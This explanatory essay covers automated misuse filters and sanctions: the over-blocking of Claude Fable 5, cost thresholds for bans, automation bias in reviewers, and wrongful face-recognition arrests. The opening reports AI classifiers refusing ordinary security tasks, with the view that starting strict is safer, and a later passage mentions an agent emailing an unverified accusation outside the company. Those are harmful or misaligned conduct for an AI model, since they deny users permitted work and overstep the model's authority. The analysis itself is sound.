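Misuse filters are meant to detect users who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra filters. Security researchers complained almost immediately. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who said the model rejected even a harmless task like reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist,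 said a request to write secure code could trigger the filter, apparently because of keywords in the request.

According to cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), another researcher set off the filter by asking for a code review. Suiche nevertheless had some sympathy for Anthropic, and thought starting with strict filters and loosening them was better than starting too loose. None of these complaints gives an error rate, and people whose requests went through had no reason to post about it.

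The notice said only that the user's message had been flagged as relating to cybersecurity or biology. A biologist who triggered the filter with an ordinary question would not learn which of the two topics it had detected or which words had triggered it.

By September, Anthropic had reduced false positives in Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5 at launch, and allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still expected to block some harmless work, because the new model was better at hacking and the company wanted a wider safety margin. Anthropic counts a blocked use as a false positive only if it is one that "the classifier is not intended to block". If it deliberately blocks a technique that both attackers and defenders use, the count leaves out defenders who are blocked from using it.

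Anthropic and OpenAI both offer vetted security professionals more access, and Anthropic does the same for life scientists. Vetting makes good use of evidence from outside the conversation, because a filter can't distinguish a defender from an attacker when both ask the same question. It helps students and unpaid volunteers much less if they can't pass.

The sanction was mild. When the filter triggered, the conversation switched from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Palmiotti lost time and patience over the blog post, but she could have lost her account if the same filter had closed accounts.

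### What staff can undo

| Action taken by mistake | What remains after staff correct it |
|---|---|
| Switching a user to a weaker model | A delayed or poorer answer |
| Pausing an agent | Lost time, and sometimes a half-finished job |
| Cutting an agent's access | Lost time and perhaps a missed deadline |
| Locking a user out of a system | Lost work, and a wait for somebody with the power to reverse it |
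| Closing an account | Any data the company has deleted |
| Emailing a regulator, investors or the press | The accusation itself |

Even a pause can do lasting damage at the wrong moment. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave records split between the old system and the new one, and one that stops while fending off an intruder leaves the intruder free to continue. Developers can reduce the first problem by having agents save their work at points where stopping is safe, and the second by having a person ready to take over.

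For emails, the company has to act before the message is sent. It could hold every message from an agent to a new outside address until an employee releases it. The drug company's accusation would then have waited in a queue, and somebody could have checked the files to see whether it was true.

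## How much evidence each sanction should require

A company can pause an AI agent on weak evidence because it can start the agent again. It needs much stronger evidence to close somebody's account or call the police. A formula from decision theory gives a minimum probability of guilt for each sanction, but its accuracy depends on the estimates used.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a flagged person really broke the rule. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrongful sanction and C_FN the cost of a missed violation. If the company imposes the sanction, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected harm is p × C_FN. The sanction is the less harmful choice when

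p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general rule for classifiers. Applied to enforcement, it means a company should impose a sanction only when the probability that a flag is right exceeds the harm of a wrongful sanction divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of a miss. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a wrongful permanent ban is 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold for a ban is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. If a wrongful short pause is a quarter as bad as a miss, the threshold for a pause is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. A flag with a 60% chance of being right therefore justifies the pause but not the ban.

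The harm attributed to missing an offender should include only what the sanction would have prevented. OpenAI's ban on the future Tumbler Ridge killer prevented no harm, because the killer had a second account. If bans prevent only half the harm because offenders come back, the certainty required for a ban rises from 95% to almost 98%.

### Scores, costs and who sets them

The rule needs a true probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. An example from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, applies the rule to a lender that loses five times as much by accepting a bad borrower as by rejecting a good one. The lender should reject anyone with more than a one in six chance of being a bad borrower. But this works only if the data are representative and the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 30% of the people it scores at 0.3 are bad borrowers.

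If a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the pictures show abuse, a score of 0.95 means the odds are 19 to 1 that a picture shows abuse. On a service where one picture in 1,000 shows abuse, the same score means odds of about 1 to 53, or less than 2%. A company that applied its 95% threshold to the raw scores would ban about 50 innocent people for each guilty one at that score. It could recalibrate the scores using confirmed flags from its own service, but only if its reviewers had judged those flags correctly.

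People also disagree about the costs. A parent who has lost ten years of photographs and a detective who has just found an abused child will probably choose very different rows of this table:

| How bad is a wrongful ban compared with a miss? | Ban above |
|---|---|
| A tenth as bad | 9% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 5 times as bad | 83% |
| 20 times as bad | 95% |
| 100 times as bad | 99% |

The company that decides how much evidence a ban requires doesn't bear the full harm of either kind of mistake. A wrongly banned user loses the account, and a child suffers the abuse that the company misses. Suppose that a wrongful ban costs the company $50 in lost advertising, while missing a guilty user costs it an average of $5,000 in fines and bad publicity. If the company considered only its own losses, it would ban anyone with more than a 1% chance of being guilty.

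These objections are good reasons not to let a company apply the rule in private. The rule is still useful in reverse, because a company's threshold shows how it weighs wrongful bans against missed violations. A company that bans people when it is 70% sure they broke the rules is treating a wrongful ban as only 2.3 times as bad as a missed violation, and a regulator could ask it to defend that number.

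### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 flags, of which 100 are correct. A reviewer then confirms 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the incorrect ones, which leaves 95 correct flags and 45 incorrect ones. Precision rises from 10% to about 68%, which is enough for the pause but not for the ban.

The reviewer alone could reach the 95% bar only by wrongly confirming no more than about one in 190 innocent people. A second reviewer with the same error rates, working independently, would raise precision to about 98%, but together they would miss about 10 of the 100 violations.

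If the flag sways the first reviewer, who then confirms the flags on 40% of the innocent people instead of 5%, there are 360 wrong flags alongside the 95 correct ones. Precision is then only about 21%, although the company could still truthfully say that a trained person had checked every case.

### How easily flags sway people

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, finds that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

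*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate. They had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was simulated and made many mistakes, so the effect in a real clinic could be quite different.

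*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about false positives. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with an AI program's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans had at least one false mark. At the falsely marked places, the three least experienced readers rated an aneurysm "certainly absent" in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The three most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way, but three people are too few to show that experience protects against the bias.

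The program also helped readers find more of the aneurysms, 97% with it and 88% without it, and overall they were no more likely to give a false alarm. But two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they doubted, for fear of legal consequences. A moderator deciding whether to clear a suspected child abuser may feel much the same.

Reviewers also reject an AI's output less often when rejecting it takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate people made no difference. If a moderator has to write a justification to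 clear a user but can confirm a flag with one click, the company should expect more wrong confirmations.

Participants also caught 82% of the mistyped figures but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. A moderator may similarly see at once that a chessboard isn't abuse but fail to recognise that a photograph was taken for a doctor.

Other studies find less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that 9.0% of a sample of the public and 3.9% of US military cadets followed wrong AI advice, and that both groups were more likely to reject good advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four gave experts tasks that matched their work, so professional moderators may do better than people recruited online.

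But professionals who are willing to reject an AI's advice can still fail to screen out bad advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany AI recommendations on hiring or lending. The professionals followed 55% of the recommendations whether or not the AI was biased.

The 40% in the review example is invented, and a real moderator could do much better. A company could measure its own figure by putting pictures it knows are innocent into the review queue, marked as flagged.

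### A witness who is shown a lookalike

Police face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs and returns the people who look most like the suspect. If the suspect isn't in the database, every result is wrong. Officers often check a result by showing the person's photograph to a witness. This check is not independent of the software, which picked the person for looking like the suspect, so a witness may well make the same mistake.

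Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, was the first person publicly known to have been wrongly arrested because of a false match, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives his side of the case.

In October 2018 somebody stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security video was poorly lit, and the thief wore a hat and never looked directly at the camera. A search using a still from the video returned the photograph on Williams's expired driving licence but not the newer one on his current licence. That omission should have made the detective doubt the match.

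The detective put the newer photograph in a set of six and had a colleague show them to a security consultant for Shinola. She hadn't been in the shop that day and had seen only the same video, and police had told her that face recognition had produced the lead. She compared the six photographs with a still from the video and chose Williams. The detective then requested an arrest warrant without disclosing any of this. He also left out his belief that the thief had robbed other shops, and the fact that a number plate from those thefts had no connection to Williams.

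Police arrested Williams outside his home on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. He had been driving home from work, outside Detroit, at the time of the theft, but the detective had never checked where he was. Detroit later paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

Such a witness adds little evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of face recognition leads are right and a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time. If the witness picks an innocent suspect only 10% of the time, a positive identification raises the chance of guilt from 10% to 40%. If the innocent suspect looks so much like the culprit that the witness picks him 50% of the time, the chance rises only to about 12%. The consultant's choice may have added even less, because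 she had no memory of the thief.

Irrelevant information can bias whom people identify. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) had 149 members of the public compare a suspect's picture with three lookalikes, all presumably innocent. The researchers described one of the three, chosen at random, as having convictions for similar crimes. Among participants who identified somebody, 51% chose that man, compared with the third expected by chance. In a separate task, random confidence scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom participants identified.

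According to BridgeDetroit, the ACLU knows of at least 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports on one woman who spent six months in jail. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that police may not arrest someone based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

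Requiring some corroboration isn't enough. Detroit's 2019 policy already prohibited arrests based solely on a facial recognition match, but in February 2023 police there arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), police in the known Detroit cases had also shown a witness the suspect's photograph, which the ACLU considers a "rigged lineup".

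The settlement with Williams deals with that problem directly. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) sets out the rules, which the court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest anyone on a face recognition lead alone or on a lead plus a lineup. They need other reliable evidence, such as phone data or DNA.
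- They may not hold a lineup until independent evidence links the person to the crime.
- They may not tell the witness that face recognition produced the lead, and must show the photographs one at a time.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead, and two supervisors must approve a request for a warrant.
- The report on a lead must disclose flaws in the suspect's picture and how many other photographs of the same person are in the database.

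The last rule would have drawn attention to Williams's current licence photograph. Detroit also allows searches only for violent crimes and serious home invasions, so the watch theft would not qualify today.

BridgeDetroit reports that searches fell from about 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and that only one of the nine produced a lead. So few searches leave little opportunity for wrongful arrests, so the numbers don't show how well the other rules work. The police also don't know how many arrests or convictions the searches led to, so nobody can say how many crimes now go unsolved.

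### Pausing before banning

A provisional measure is a limited step that the company can fully undo, such as pausing uploads while somebody checks a flag. When this option exists, a ban should require more evidence, because the company no longer has to choose between a ban and doing nothing. Suppose a pause prevents 80% of the harm that a ban would prevent. With the earlier figures, a pause is worthwhile when the probability that the flag is correct is above about 24%, but a ban is better than a pause only above 99%, up from 95% without the pause option.

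There seems to be no published trial that compares pauses with immediate bans. The best evidence is Discord's bug, which turned a short pause into a ban for about 8,400 people.

Pausing an account, like banning it, warns an offender, who may then delete evidence or persuade a child to move to another app. The company can copy the account's contents before pausing it, and if the police ask, it can leave the account open for a fixed time while they investigate.

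Companies can also help the possible victim without punishing anyone. Levy and Robinson suggest running a program on the user's own device that looks for signs of grooming, warns the possible victim and encourages them to report the conversation. A false alarm could damage an innocent friendship, a risk Levy and Robinson want studied further, but it wouldn't send the police to anyone's home.

A pause also needs a time limit, because a short one may be only a nuisance but a longer one can do serious harm. A month without email, for example, can make a house purchase fall through. If a long pause would do three times as much harm as a miss, the company could justify it only when the chance of guilt was above 75%. If reviewers still put that chance at 40% after a week, they should probably lift the pause.

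### Checking a random sample of flags

A random audit would reveal Meta's error rate, and it would also have worked in Michigan. The state eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings and reversed 70% of them. It could have estimated that rate to within about five percentage points by checking a random sample of 400 findings in the system's first months.

Auditors need larger samples to measure rare errors. If an auditor finds no mistakes in 400 bans, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. At that rate, a company that disables 270,000 accounts a year, as Google did in 2021, would ban about 2,000 innocent people. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 bans and find no mistakes.

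The auditor should judge each case before seeing what the detector or the first reviewer decided. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of AI-generated advertisements, reviewers who could see an AI judge's findings accepted 75% of its flags about products. When reviewers worked without seeing them, only 46% of the judge's flags turned out to be right. The paper notes that the first set of advertisements probably had more defects, which could explain the difference. That is plausible, but it also means the 75% can't be used as an estimate of precision.

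Auditors can work on cases the company has already decided, so audits don't delay sanctions or alert offenders. The more serious child-safety objection is that audits take skilled reviewers away from new reports and expose more people to images of abuse. Auditing a sample of a few thousand cases a year keeps both effects small.

Publishing audit findings also matters. The settlement required Detroit to audit its earlier face recognition arrests. The police confirmed in 2026 that they had finished the audit but couldn't immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

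### Telling people what they are accused of

A specific accusation gives an innocent person something to disprove. Prosecutors in Kentucky dropped the charges against Alain Vizcay Osorio, the plaintiff in the lawsuit there, after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank when somebody presented a fraudulent cheque. He could do this only because he knew the time and place. The father in San Francisco, however, defended his photographs to Google without knowing that the company also objected to a video.

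Giving an accused person reasons is of little use if nobody checks the reply. Richard Dillon, who was later cleared, told police in Florida that he had been more than 300 miles away when a man tried to lure a child from a McDonald's. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that the police used a face recognition match as their key evidence against his alibi.

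Giving reasons could help offenders evade the detector. This is a real danger with grooming, because an offender who knew which phrase had triggered the flag could stop using it. To reduce this risk, the company could name the rule, the date and the conversation without giving the score or identifying the phrase. It could also delay the notice while the police secure evidence, provided the delay has a fixed end.

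### Restoring accounts after the police clear somebody

In the earlier example, a careful reviewer confirmed 140 flags, of which 95 were right and 45 were wrong. Suppose the police investigate all 140 people, clear 90% of the innocent ones and mistakenly clear 10% of the guilty ones. About 19% of the 50 people they clear are guilty, which is just below the threshold for even a short pause.

How strongly a police clearance suggests innocence depends on why it was given. If the police clear half of the guilty people, mostly for lack of time or evidence, 54% of the 88 people they clear will be guilty. Child-safety advocates can reasonably object to giving all 88 their accounts back, but a 54% chance of guilt is still far below the 95% that a permanent ban requires. The company could return their email, contacts and files, apart from the disputed material, and keep them out of services where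 adults can message children.

Little direct evidence shows how well reinstatement works, because companies don't publish what happens after they restore such accounts. The two fathers' cases show only the harm of refusing. A sensible rule would be to restore the account after a finding of innocence unless the company has evidence the police didn't have. Google still objected to the video in the San Francisco father's account, but the police had obtained a warrant for his videos before they concluded that no crime had occurred.
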